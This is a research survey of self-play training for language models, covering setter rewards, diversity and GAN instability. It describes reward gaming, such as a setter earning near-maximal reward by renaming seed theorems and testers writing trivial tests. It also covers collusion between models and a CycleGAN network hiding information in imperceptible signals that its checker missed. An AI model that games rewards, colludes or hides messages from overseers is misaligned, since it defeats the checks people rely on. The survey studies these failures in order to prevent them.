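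Showing the setter a target mattered more. The second and fourth versions both lack a guide and differ mainly in that only the second shows the setter an unproved theorem. The fourth produced many theorems of suitable difficulty, but they didn't help with the targets. The frozen setter, which also saw the targets, helped until the solver had mastered its problems. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, also uses a frozen setter.

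After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the target theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family. The larger model had only four attempts at each theorem, about 13,000 in total, and no training on them. All these counts come from theorems the solver trained on, so they don't show how well it would do on new ones.

### Stability and progress

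Pu and colleagues concluded from the gate experiments described earlier that a strict gate is enough to keep self-play stable. Lean is about as strict as a gate can be, since a false theorem has no valid proof and so earns neither model a reward. With a setter that never saw a target, self-play behind this gate was stable, but the solver did only about as well as one trained without a setter.

Stability means the solver keeps its abilities, and progress means it gets better at the reference tasks, the outside problems the designer cares about. A strict gate helps with stability by keeping out false answers, but it can't ensure progress because it doesn't depend on the reference tasks. Lean will even accept a theorem whose premises contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction.

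The count of solvable new theorems doesn't measure progress either, since it was highest without the guide. Bailey and colleagues also found that, as the solver came closer to proving a target, it trained on more of the theorems written for that target. They take this as a sign that the theorems were useful, but it could also happen because the solver was getting better at proving theorems in general.

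The setter has to get information about the reference tasks from its prompt, its reward or the material it works from. A general quality score doesn't provide that information. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) has one model play both roles and rewards the setter for lowering the solver's reward, which on its own would favour unanswerable questions. The method also uses a quality score that the model gives itself. Such a score can favour clear, sensible questions, but it can't favour the ones that help with a particular problem, because it has no target to compare them with.

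### Rewarding measured improvement

The most direct way to find out whether problems are useful is to train on them and measure the result. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, built a system called SOAR that does this. They collected competition mathematics problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, had failed in all 128 attempts. One copy of this model acts as the setter and writes questions with answers, in groups of 64. For each group, the system trains a copy of the solver for ten steps, tests it on 64 of the hard problems and gives the whole group the reward

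accuracy after training − accuracy before training.

It then discards the trained copy. But if recent rewards average more than 0.01, the copy trained on the best group becomes the new starting point. The setter never sees the hard problems and learns about them only through this reward.

In the earlier payoff table, learning progress meant improvement on the new task itself. SOAR measures improvement on outside problems instead, so a setter that taught the solver a useless private notation would get no reward.

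Sundaram and colleagues tested the setter's questions by training fresh solvers on the most successful groups of them, along with half of the hard problems. In the other half, these solvers solved about 19% of the problems from MATH, a standard benchmark, within 32 attempts. Solvers trained on the hard problems alone solved 9.6%, and four times as many training attempts per problem added only 2.8 percentage points. On HARP, a second benchmark, the setter's questions added 4.2 points.

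The team also trained three setters to write moderately difficult questions, and one setter's questions led to little or no progress. These setters had lost much of their variety. They scored 10.8 on an estimate of the number of distinct ideas in a set of 128 questions, compared with 34.9 for the untrained model and 32.0 and 34.7 for setters rewarded for measured improvement. The untrained model sometimes wrote useful sets too, so training on measured improvement mainly made setters write good sets more reliably.

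Claude 4.5 Sonnet, acting as a judge, found that only 32.8% of the useful questions had a fully correct solution, although 63% were mathematically well posed. Setters rewarded for difficulty produced correct solutions more often (55%), but their questions helped less. Checking is still necessary. Errors had little time to build up here because each solver trained on at most 256 of these questions, together with real problems that had correct answers. Rewards also depended on the measured effect on real problems, so groups of questions whose errors did harm earned low rewards.

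The drawbacks are noisy rewards and heavy computation. One extra correct answer among 64 test problems changes the measured accuracy by about 0.016, which is more than the threshold for moving to a new starting point. All 64 questions in a group also share one reward, so a useless question in a good group is rewarded as much as the best one. When *CompassPlay* rebuilt SOAR for coding, each setter update required 16 short training runs, and the 256 questions in an update received only two to four different rewards. The solver ended up less accurate than it started. But this was one run of 20 updates with five departures from the original method, so it is weak evidence against SOAR.

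### Predicting improvement from gradients

*CompassPlay* replaces the trial training runs with a prediction. Let L(θ) be the solver's loss on reference problems with known solutions, where θ stands for the solver's parameters and a lower loss is better. Let *h* be the gradient of that loss, the direction in parameter space in which it rises fastest, and let *g* be the gradient of the solver's loss on a new task with a verified solution. A small training step of size η on the new task changes the parameters from θ to θ − η*g*. To first order, the reference loss becomes

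L(θ − η*g*) ≈ L(θ) − η(*g* · *h*).

The step therefore reduces the reference loss by about η(*g* · *h*). Training on the new task should help with the reference problems if the two gradients point in similar directions, because the product is then positive, and should make no difference if they are at right angles. The system only has to calculate two gradients, and it can score each task separately.

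The product also grows with the length of *g*, whether or not the direction improves. Suppose the solver has two parameters and *h* = (1, 0). A task with gradient (0.6, 0.8) has a product of 0.6, and one with gradient (2, 4) has a product of 2, even though its gradient points further from *h*. *CompassPlay* therefore rewards the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 0.6 for the first task and 0.45 for the second. The cosine ranks tasks by the predicted improvement per unit of distance the parameters move. With one run of each, average coding accuracy was 58.3% using the cosine and 56.0% using the product.

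The prediction holds only for small steps. It also concerns the probability the solver assigns to a known solution, not whether the solver could find that solution unaided.

In the main coding experiment, the reference was a set of 32 mathematics problems that the setter never saw. Over the last quarter of training, the solver averaged 58.4% on coding benchmarks and 50.4% on mathematics across three runs, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% for the Absolute Zero reward. However, the gradient calculations increased compute from 71 to 95 GPU-hours. When both methods had about 69 GPU-hours, the gains shrank to 1.0 points in coding and 0.7 in mathematics, and with 60 there was almost no difference. The mathematics result is also less surprising because the reward itself used mathematics problems.

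In the theorem-proving version, the reference was poorly chosen. The setter read a seed, which was a theorem the solver had already proved, and the reference was the solver's proof of that seed. Every gradient has a cosine of 1 with itself, so the setter could get almost the maximum reward by repeating the seed with new names. This explains the 96% rate of near-copies mentioned earlier. An audit at iteration 39 had already found that 77.5% of the eligible theorems were exact copies apart from names and spacing.

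The first-order argument was still correct, since training on a copy does reduce the loss on the original. But the solver had already proved the original, so reducing that loss had little value. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by showing their setter theorems that the solver had never proved. A copy of one of those would usually have a solve rate of zero and so earn nothing.

To discourage near-copies, *CompassPlay* multiplied the cosine by 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct tokens (words and symbols) that the new theorem shares with the seed, divided by the number that appear in either. An exact copy scores 0. A theorem with a cosine of 0.9 and an overlap of 0.8 scores 0.18, while one with a cosine of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.3 scores 0.35. The share of near-copies stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to 150. A setter might still avoid the penalty by restating the seed in different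 symbols, but *CompassPlay* doesn't report that happening.

With this change, the solver had proved 2,031 of the 3,323 targets after 150 iterations, compared with 2,010 when the setter was rewarded for difficulty. It reached 2,010 after 93 iterations, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. *CompassPlay* also tested each half of the reward separately. Averaged over iterations 15 to 115, the solver had proved 13.6 more targets with the combined reward than with the difficulty reward, 3.1 more with the cosine alone, and 7.9 fewer with novelty alone.

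Each figure comes from a single run. With the cosine alone as the reward, 71% of the setter's eligible theorems were near-copies at iteration 115, yet its solver did slightly better than the one trained with the difficulty reward. A difference this small may be chance, or the solvers may have learned little from the new theorems under any of the rewards.

### Starting from real problems and documents

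In *GASP*, Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) gave a coding setter real problems to aim for. From 601 competition problems, they selected 146 that a seven-billion-parameter model had failed in 100 attempts at every checkpoint of several ordinary training runs. The setter reads one of these problems, called the goalpost, and writes an easier version that the solver gets right 30% to 70% of the time. Then it sees only the easier version and writes a harder one that the solver gets right 10% to 50% of the time. The reward depends only on the solve rate, so the goalpost influences the setter only through its prompt.

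One goalpost is to find how far a man in iron armour can travel on a grid where he gets stuck in any square next to a magnet. The setter's easier version is to find the largest open region in a maze. This keeps the idea of connected squares but loses the original's difficulty, which is that one sticking square can be within reach of several separate regions. The harder version adds diagonal moves and "additional complex patterns of walls", but the extra walls don't require a new method. Jana and colleagues acknowledge that the setter often copied a goalpost's story instead of its underlying idea, and that it tended to make problems harder by adding constraints.

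Three training runs together solved 11 of the 146 goalposts in at least one of 100 attempts at some checkpoint. After solving a problem, a solver often failed it at the next checkpoint. When the setter aimed directly for hard problems without the easier step, three runs solved only two. This suggests that the intermediate problems helped, but the counts are small.

On separate test problems, the solver found a correct program within 20 attempts 33.7% of the time, compared with 31.2% for the Absolute Zero Reasoner, a difference of about five or six of the 216 problems. The true advantage could be smaller, because Jana and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each run using the same problems and had only one published version of the Absolute Zero Reasoner to compare with. Ordinary training on the real problems did almost as well, at 33.1%. Combining it with the setter's problems gave the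 best result, 34.5%.

Documents constrain the setter more loosely. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the setter reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer comes from that passage. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage. The setter's reward is highest when half of the solver's attempts succeed. After 50 training steps, the setter read a passage about the solar system and asked for the diameter of the Moon, which the passage stated. After 480 steps, it used the same passage to write a problem about the geometry of eclipses on another planet.

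Training with documents raised a four-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of benchmarks from 35.8 to 43.9, while training without them raised it to 40.7. The solver improved more slowly with a fixed setter than with a trained one. To check that the trained setter was adapting, Liu, Jin and colleagues gave questions from different stages of training to one fixed solver. Its success rate fell from 55% to 35%, which suggests that the questions became harder, although vaguer questions could have caused the same fall.

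The form of the difficulty reward mattered about as much as the documents. With documents available, the average score was 40.7 with the Absolute Zero reward and 44.9 with the reward that peaks at a solve rate of one half. (The first figure should probably be about 41.9, the average implied by its separate scores for mathematics and general reasoning.) In the software-repair game, by contrast, the solve rate added almost nothing.

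Multiple-choice questions may explain part of the difference. Many of the setter's questions had four options, and the Absolute Zero reward is almost at its maximum when the solver guesses at random among four. The reward that peaks at a 50% success rate would still be at about 0.8 of its maximum, but the setter could increase it by writing questions that the solver gets right more often. Liu, Jin and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

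The obvious first step for a designer who already has hard problems is to show them to the setter. This requires almost no extra resources and had the clearest benefit in the Lean experiments. Documents suit a designer who wants broad improvement and has no particular problems in mind. A guide or a gradient reward is worth adding if the setter's problems become less relevant to the targets. The designer can then use trial training runs to check whether these signals, which take less compute, are rewarding the right things.

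### Mapping the space of theorems

Relevant problems can still be too similar. *OpenSIR* (2025) reports that without a reward for diversity, its setter kept producing a few narrow types of mathematics problem. Jana and colleagues rejected new problems that were too similar to earlier ones. When they removed this filter, the problems in some runs became less varied, and results differed more from run to run.

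In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) treat theorems as points on a graph to describe what a setter should cover. Two theorems are linked if every solver of the kind under study would prove them at similar rates. The setter moves from a theorem the solver can prove to a linked one, which the solver can usually prove too. Training on the linked theorem brings further theorems within reach.

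They prove that the number of theorems the solver can prove grows exponentially if the graph is well connected and training works reliably. Well connected means that, for any finite group of theorems, at least a fixed share of its members' links lead outside the group. If that share is half and the solver fails to learn 5% of the theorems each round, the guaranteed number grows by about 18% per round. An endless line of theorems fails the condition, because a stretch of a million theorems has only two links leading out.

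Even exponential growth in what a solver proves can be worthless, since the solver could just prove more and longer arithmetic statements. Chen and Li therefore also consider how much lies within a few steps of what the solver knows. One example is a ring of 12 theorems, each linked to the next.

| Theorems the solver can prove | Theorems within one step | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 8 | 0.6 |
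| 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 10 | 12 | 1 |

Both solvers know six theorems, but the second can reach the whole ring in one step. To calculate the diversity of a training set, pick one of its theorems at random, move along a random link and record where you land. If *q*ᵢ is the probability of landing on theorem *i*, the diversity on this ring is

1 / (12 × Σ*q*ᵢ²).

For the second set, every theorem has a probability of 1/12, which gives the maximum of 1. For the first, four theorems have a probability of 1/6, four have 1/12 and the rest have 0, which gives 0.6. On a graph where some theorems have more links than others, the formula adjusts for how often a long random walk would visit each one. The number of steps can also be changed.

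Chen and Li's improved setter chooses among a theorem's neighbours to maximise this diversity. Suppose theorems form clusters of 100, with each theorem linked to the 99 others in its cluster and to one theorem in each of two other clusters. A setter that picks links at random leaves the cluster about 2% of the time, while the improved setter leaves about two-thirds of the time. This is because the 99 neighbours inside the cluster lead to nearly the same places, so together they count as roughly one choice, and each of the two outside neighbours counts as another. For the same reason, the improved setter would be less likely to pick renamed copies of a theorem, which would all belong to one cluster.

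This result is theoretical, and Chen and Li haven't tried it with a language model. A real setter would have to find a theorem's neighbours and estimate how much their surroundings overlap. For the estimate, Chen and Li propose training a separate model that places theorems close together if random walks from them tend to end in the same places. The setter would also still need an anchor, because a graph of all theorems includes whole regions of pointless "or" statements, and a setter that explored the graph evenly would spend time on those too.

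## Shared weights, side payments and hidden codes

The setter and the solver often have a lot in common, and in the Absolute Zero Reasoner they are the same network. A designer also decides whether the two players share a reward, how much of the other's work each one sees, and how long the same pair trains together. Any of these choices could make collusion easier.

### Whether one model would go easy on itself

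Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, argue that a single model can't safely write both programs and their tests, because if it can read a program before testing it, it will write trivial tests to earn an easy reward. They therefore train two models. The coder (the solver) writes eight programs for each question. The tester (the setter) reads each program and writes sets of five tests meant to expose its bugs.

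Reading the program lets the tester write a test for a particular mistake. One task was to search a list for every distinct set of three numbers that adds up to a target. The coder's program passed the human-written tests but didn't skip repeated answers. After training, the tester tried the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 with a target of 0, which makes the program return the same three numbers more than once.

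Let P be the share of new tests that a program passes. On a question with no recorded past failures, the coder earns P. Half of the tester's reward depends on the share of its tests that are valid, and the other half on the share that the program fails. If every test is valid, the tester earns 0.5 + 0.5(1 − P), and the two rewards add up to

P + 0.5 + 0.5(1 − P) = 1 + 0.5P.

| Tests | P | Coder's reward | Tester's reward | Total |
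|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A tester that earns only its own reward loses 0.25 by switching from hard tests to trivial ones, whereas a player that collected both rewards would gain 0.25. The incentive to switch is half as strong once the system has past failures to replay, because the combined reward is then 0.75 + 0.75H + 0.25P, where H is the pass rate on the old tests.

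This incentive comes from the validity half of the tester's reward. If validity has weight α and difficulty has weight 1 − α, the combined reward is 1 + αP. Setting α to zero would make the combined reward constant, so a pooled player would gain nothing from easy tests. But Wang and colleagues found that the tester's training became unstable with α at zero. Its score for tests that were both valid and good at finding bugs was 3.94, compared with 7.14 when α was 0.5.

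### Sharing weights without sharing rewards

A model that plays both roles doesn't normally collect both rewards. Policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, make an output more or less likely according to the reward credited to that output. Suppose the model writes a program *c* and tests *t*, and let R_C and R_T be their rewards after subtracting the average for each role. The usual update moves the weights in the direction

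R_C ∇log π(*c*) + R_T ∇log π(*t*),

where ∇log π(*c*) is the direction that makes the program more likely and ∇log π(*t*) does the same for the tests. If the designer pooled the rewards, the direction would be

(R_C + R_T)(∇log π(*c*) + ∇log π(*t*)).

Unlike the usual update, the pooled update includes the term R_C ∇log π(*t*), which makes tests more likely when the program does well on them.

In the table's example, the model writes a hard set of tests and a trivial set for the same program. As tests, the hard set earns 0.75 and the trivial set earns 0.5. The trivial set is below the average of 0.625, so the update makes it less likely. The program's perfect score on the trivial tests doesn't change this, because the update credits that score to the program. With pooled rewards, the hard set earns 1.25 and the trivial set earns 1.5, so the update makes the trivial set more likely.

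Trivial tests don't help train the coder either, because GRPO changes nothing when all eight programs earn the same reward.

Published systems, including the Absolute Zero Reasoner, generally keep the setter's and solver's credit separate. In *CompassPlay*, the setter maximises only its own reward, even in the coding experiments, where it shares weights with the solver.

Rewards could still be pooled in other ways. A model might write a program and its tests in a single response and receive one reward for both. Selecting runs by their total reward, like the in-game selection described earlier, would also favour pairs that make each other's tasks easier. If a designer pools the rewards, rebalancing them won't help. Doubling the tester's reward in the example makes the total 2 whatever the pass rate, so neither trivial tests nor correct programs would raise it.

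Shared weights can also carry learning from one role to the other. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) lists this as a main advantage. Its setter learns to write correct mathematical versions of optimisation problems, a skill its solver needs to reconstruct them from a description. The software-repair game described earlier also worked best when one model trained in both roles. The same transfer could spread bad habits, but separate rewards create no particular incentive to write easy tests.

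### The comparison that Code-A1 leaves out

Wang and colleagues assumed that a single model would collude but didn't measure whether it did. They cite research on models that tamper with their own rewards, but in their single-model comparison, the model wrote the tests without access to the program. The table gives average scores on three coding benchmarks for the model with 1.5 billion parameters.

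| | Tester sees only the question | Tester also sees the program |
|---|---|---|
| One model in both roles | 55.88% | Not tested |
| Two separate models | 55.00% | 56.95% |

The claim about collusion is about the untested combination. The other three results provide no evidence that separating the models helped by itself, since two models did slightly worse than one when the tester saw only the question. The improvement came from letting the tester read the program.

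The overall gains were also small. Training on human-written tests gave 56.23%, 0.7 points below the full system. With three billion parameters, the full system scored 66.15%, compared with 65.14% for human-written tests and 64.67% for one model in both roles. With seven billion, the scores were 70.72%, 70.37% and 70.39%. Wang and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so the smallest of these differences may be due to chance. A system that matches human-written tests is still useful where nobody has written any, although it needs a correct solution to each question to check the tester's work.

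They did see trivial tests in one experiment, which used two separate models and rewarded the tester only for validity. The tester wrote easy tests because its reward gave it no reason to write harder ones.

*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) trains one language model in both roles, with a separate adapter (a small set of added weights) for each. For every problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 test inputs. An input counts as good if some programs crash on it and others don't, and as bad if every program runs normally. The system discards inputs that crash all the programs, because they are probably invalid.

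This rule gives the tester no credit for an easy input. After five rounds, the four-billion-parameter version of the model solved 46.7% of programming-competition problems from the CodeContests dataset on a single attempt, up from 41.7%. A seven-billion-parameter model improved from 23.2% to 29.3%. But the tester again saw only the problem, not the programs, so ACE doesn't fill the gap in the table.

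### Supervisors who protect the people they supervise

Economists have a well-developed theory of what happens when two players find a way to share their rewards. Tirole (1985) considers an owner, a supervisor and a worker in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, an early version of a 1986 article. The worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The supervisor checks a sample and reports the number of faults, but can understate it.

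If the owner can see every payment, they can solve the problem by giving the supervisor a fixed wage, so that lying brings no benefit, and paying the worker according to the report. This fails if the worker can reward the supervisor in secret. The worker gains from a good report and can share the gain, so both prefer a report that lists no faults. In Tirole's extreme case, where the owner otherwise observes only that the parts arrived, the report becomes worthless and the owner does better without a supervisor.

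Tirole points out that these hidden rewards are rarely money, because money leaves evidence. Workers can instead refrain from striking, and defence contractors can give jobs to officials they have dealt with. Such bargains have no legal force, but people who expect to keep working together have a reason to honour them.

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a supervisor who misreports what an inspection found from one who agrees not to inspect. The tester in *Code-A1* can't misreport, because the system runs its tests on a correct solution and replaces wrong answers. A tester that writes trivial tests is more like a supervisor who has stopped inspecting. A validity check doesn't catch trivial tests, since a test can be valid and still find nothing.

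Suppose the worker gets a bonus of 100 for a clean report and the supervisor has found faults. The worker would give up as much as 100 for the supervisor to hide them. Favours are usually worth less to the receiver than they cost the giver, so suppose the supervisor values each unit given at 0.6. The worker's best offer is then worth 60 to the supervisor. If the owner pays the supervisor at least 60 for proof of faults, the side deal is no longer worth making.

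If one inspection in ten finds faults, this reward costs the owner an average of 6 per inspection. The owner could instead cut the worker's bonus to 50. A reward of 30 would then be enough, but the worker would have less reason to be careful. The proof must also be hard to forge, or the supervisor could earn the reward by inventing faults.

The same calculation applies to *Code-A1*. When easier tests raise the pass rate, the coder gains the full increase and the tester loses half that amount. If the coder could transfer reward to the tester, both could gain whenever each unit the coder gave up was worth more than 0.5 to the tester. Doubling the tester's reward would remove the gain from any such deal, provided that each unit the coder gave up was worth at most one unit to the tester. Each model would still receive its own reward, so the coder would still benefit from correct programs.

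*Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Laffont, 1997) works out which contracts prevent collusion when the colluding parties have private information. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) models paying for a public good, and proves that the principal, who designs the contract, loses nothing by considering only contracts that leave no gain from colluding. But the best of these contracts is less efficient than the one the principal could use if collusion were impossible.

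Tirole suggests another defence: give the supervisor a fixed sum to divide among several workers, so that it can't be generous to all of them. GRPO's group-relative scores have a similar effect because they add up to zero. Favouritism is still possible in both cases. A tester that reads the programs could choose tests that favour some of them, though it would lose some of its own reward.

Two models in an ordinary training loop have no means of making side payments. The coder can't transfer part of its reward, and it can't repay a favour in a later round because the update for one round gives no credit for the results of later ones. Side payments become possible only if the designer adds the models' rewards together, credits one round with the results of later rounds, or selects pairs of models by their combined score. The simplest protection is to avoid all three.

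A model might still have learned to collude in earlier training. *PROVE* (2026) tested language-model agents over repeated interactions and found a collusion rate of 65% before corrective training. After twelve updates with a penalty for collusion, the rate was 1%, while the agents' task success stayed between 86.5% and 89.3%.

The way credit was assigned mattered there too. In a smaller comparison after four updates, the version with separate credit for the task phase had a collusion rate of 8.3% and a task success rate of 86.7%. Without that credit, collusion was 25.0% and task success was 80.8%, below its level before training. A penalty for collusion can therefore damage useful behaviour if the update doesn't separate the two, though these figures don't measure how often a setter and a solver would collude.

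### A photograph hidden in a map

Two networks can collude without exchanging favours if they share a goal and one sends something to the other. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports an example in CycleGAN, a system that translates between two kinds of image. One network turned aerial photographs into street maps, and another turned the maps back into photographs. Training pushed both to reproduce the original photograph, while a third network checked that the maps looked like real ones. This was meant to make each map show what was in the photograph.

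The networks, trained on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, reconstructed photographs in far more detail than the maps appeared to show. One photograph had a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The roof was plain grey on the map, but the dots reappeared exactly in the reconstruction because the first network had stored the missing details in colour variations too faint to see.

Chu and colleagues confirmed this by adding noise to the maps. Random changes of about three levels on a 256-level brightness scale disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as any larger changes could. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth changes across neighbouring pixels made little difference, which suggests that the second network relied mostly on the hidden signal and very little on the visible map.

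Very faint changes to an image can carry a lot of information. A colour image 256 pixels wide and high contains 196,608 brightness values. If the first network raises some of them by one level and leaves the rest unchanged, it can store about 25 kilobytes without visibly altering the image.

The reward made some kind of hidden signal almost inevitable. Many photographs fit the same map, since a map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so the second network couldn't reconstruct the photograph accurately from a map without a hidden signal. Both networks adapted to the code. As training continued, smaller and smaller changes to a map could make the second network produce a chosen photograph. Chu and colleagues interpret this as cooperation.

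Separate weights didn't prevent this, and the network that checked the maps didn't detect it. A designer can often spot the risk beforehand by asking whether an honest message contains enough information to earn the full reward. If it doesn't, training will favour any way of hiding the missing information in the message.

Something similar could happen in words. In the search game described earlier, Lu and colleagues keep a question only if the model can answer it from the setter's documents. The same model plays both roles, and the roles cooperate at this step. Suppose the model came to treat any vague question as being about the first person named in the documents. A vague question could then pass the check whenever that person was the intended answer. The solver, searching without those documents, would usually fail, so the setter would earn a high reward for a bad question. Lu and colleagues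 don't report such a code, and the unrelated documents they mix into the check would make this one less reliable.

### Teaching with and without a code

Learning theory has a formal definition of collusion for a related problem, in which a teacher chooses examples and a learner uses them to identify a concept. A concept here is just a set of items, and each example states truthfully whether one item belongs to it. Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019), in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, use a definition that Goldman and Mathias proposed in 1996. Let T(C) be the examples that the teacher gives for concept C, and let L(S) be the concept that the learner names after seeing a set of examples S. Teaching succeeds if L(T(C)) = C for every concept. It is collusion-free if, in addition,

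L(S) = L(T(C)) whenever S contains T(C) and every example in S is true of C.

In other words, once the learner has the right answer, further true information never changes it. This rules out schemes in which the teacher and learner number the items and concepts beforehand, then use the fifth item to mean the fifth concept.

There are seven concepts that contain at most two of the three items *a*, *b* and *c*. The table shows three ways to teach these concepts, where "*a*" means that *a* belongs to the concept and "not *a*" means that it doesn't.

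| Concept | Agreed code | Collusion-free | No prior agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | No example | not *a*, not *b* | not *a*, not *b*, not *c* |
| {*a*} | not *b* | not *b* | *a*, not *b*, not *c* |
| {*b*} | not *c* | not *c* | *b*, not *a*, not *c* |
| {*c*} | not *a* | not *a*, *c* | *c*, not *a*, not *b* |
| {*a*, *b*} | *a* | *a* | *a*, *b* |
| {*b*, *c*} | *b* | *b* | *b*, *c* |
| {*a*, *c*} | *c* | *c* | *a*, *c* |

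With the agreed code, the teacher never needs more than one example. If the concept is empty, the teacher sends nothing, and the learner correctly answers "empty". But if someone then adds the true statement that *b* isn't in the concept, the learner changes its answer to {*a*}, because "not *b*" is the code for {*a*}. The pair fails the definition because a true statement made the learner abandon a correct answer.

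No scheme limited to one example per concept can pass. Nine pairs of concepts in this class differ by a single item. For example, {*a*} and {*a*, *b*} differ only in *b*. In each pair, at least one concept needs an example about the item they differ on. Otherwise every example for either concept would be true of both, and the learner would have to give two different answers to the same combined set. Each example can separate only one of the nine pairs, so the teacher needs at least nine examples for the seven concepts, and some concept must have at least two. The collusion-free column has exactly nine.

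The definition is more lenient than it may seem. "Not *b*" is true of four of the seven concepts, and the learner picks {*a*} only because it knows the teacher's scheme. With the examples in the last column, the learner doesn't need to know the scheme, because they rule out every other concept, but it may need up to three of them. Kirkpatrick and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general definition of collusion, but they prove that their method of constructing collusion-free schemes needs as few examples as the Goldman–Mathias rule allows. For instance, five examples are enough to teach any subset of ten items.

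Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, say this rule is still the most commonly accepted. The rule is also useful as an informal check on self-play. If someone adds a true but unnecessary sentence to a task, or renames its variables, a solver that understands the task should give the same answer, while one that relies on a private code may not. Language models can also be sensitive to wording for reasons other than collusion, so a fair comparison would make the same changes to tasks that the setter didn't write.

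### Separate weights, restricted views and unfamiliar partners

Separate weights are a weak defence on the present evidence. They gave no measurable benefit by themselves in *Code-A1*, and they didn't stop CycleGAN's networks from developing a code. They also double the number of models to train and prevent skills learned in one role from carrying over to the other. They make sense when the two roles need different skills or when training in one damages the other. Otherwise, keeping each role's reward separate is more important.

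Restricting what each player sees is more direct, but it can lower performance, depending on what the designer hides. Hiding the program from Wang and colleagues' tester lowered the coder's average score by almost two points. But a solver rarely needs the setter's working. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, the setter writes a description, a mathematical version and code for each problem, and the solver receives only the description.

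The description could still carry a code in its wording. The CycleGAN experiments suggest filtering the message. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) suppressed the hidden signal by adding a filter that removes fine detail from the generated images. The filtered system also produced better training images for a program that outlines cell nuclei in microscope pictures. For written tasks, another model could reword each problem before the solver sees it. Rewording can change the right answer, so the answer should be checked after this step.

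Chu and colleagues proposed the opposite approach of giving the extra information its own channel. If the map had an additional layer for details such as roof colour, the networks would have less need to hide them in the visible image. A designer could also stop rewarding the networks for reconstructing details that the message was not meant to contain.

Changing partners makes private arrangements less useful. Tirole recommends short working relationships for this reason, such as those of supervisors who move between teams, outside consultants, and anonymous referees who judge a paper once. He notes that consultants may know less about the organisation they are judging. Similarly, a setter that keeps changing solvers would have less information about which tasks are difficult for each one.

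In self-play, a solver could train with several setters, so that a code shared with one would help little with the others. But models that train together might all settle on the same code. A setter or solver kept out of that training would give a better test. Lu and colleagues' check would likewise be stronger if a different model answered the setter's questions from the documents.

*Code-A1* includes two comparisons of this kind. Wang and colleagues used tests from the trained tester to train a fresh coder, which scored 56.75%, compared with 56.23% for a coder trained on human-written tests and 55.40% for one trained on tests from an untrained tester. In a larger version, an untrained coder scored 65.82% when the trained tester helped it choose the best of 16 programs, and 65.13% when an untrained tester did. These gains are small, and all the models came from the same family. But the tests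 were useful to coders that the tester had never trained with, which is hard to explain if the tests' value came from a private code.

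## Preventing cycling and loss of variety during training

A game can have a good equilibrium that training never reaches. The best-known examples are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into samples, such as pictures of faces. A second network, the discriminator, receives both real examples and generated samples and estimates the probability that each one is real. Training pushes the discriminator to tell the two kinds apart and the generator to produce samples that the discriminator rates as real.

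Let D(x) be the discriminator's estimate for an example x, and let G(z) be the sample that the generator makes from random numbers z. The game is zero-sum, with the objective

min over G of max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

The first average is over real examples and the second over random inputs. If both networks could represent any function, the game would have a good equilibrium in which the generator reproduces the real data in the right proportions. The discriminator would then always output ½, because real and generated examples would be indistinguishable.

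### How a GAN goes wrong

Suppose the real data consist of two numbers, −1 and 1, in equal amounts. In mode collapse, the generator produces only one of them. The generator's score is the average rating of its samples, so against a fixed discriminator it does best by producing only the highest-rated sample. If the discriminator rates −1 at 0.6 and 1 at 0.5, the best generator produces −1 every time. Producing some 1s would reduce its score until the discriminator learns to rate −1 lower.

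That correction can start a cycle. Once the discriminator lowers its score for −1, the generator switches to 1. The discriminator then lowers its score for 1, and the generator goes back to −1.

The generator can also stop learning because the discriminator detects fakes too well. The discriminator converts a raw score *u* into a probability D that a sample is real. The slope of the generator's loss, log(1 − D), with respect to *u* is −D. The slope has size 0.5 when D is 0.5, but only 0.001 when the discriminator gives a sample a 99.9% chance of being fake, so the generator gets the weakest signal when its samples are worst. A common fix is to train the generator to maximise log D instead, which has a slope of 1 − D, or 0.999 in the same case.

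Limits on either network can remove the good equilibrium. If the real data is half −1 and half 1, and the generator can produce only one number, whatever its random input, the game has no equilibrium. When the generator produces −1, the best discriminator gives −1 a 1/3 chance of being real and 1 a 100% chance, so the generator gains by switching to 1. When it produces 1, it gains by switching back to −1 for the same reason.

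A limited discriminator causes the opposite problem, an equilibrium that is easy to reach but useless. Suppose its raw score must be a straight line, *u* = *a* + *bx*, and the generator always produces 0. The real numbers also average 0, so the discriminator can do no better than set *a* and *b* to zero and rate everything at ½. Neither side can gain by changing, even though the generator never produces either real number.

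### Circling an equilibrium

The standard mathematical model of cycling is the bilinear game, in which each player's payoff is a linear function of its own move. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) notes that such games capture the difficulty of GAN training and can represent some simple GANs. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) uses the simplest case, with payoff *xy*. One player chooses *x* to minimize the payoff, and the other chooses *y* to maximize it. The only equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0.

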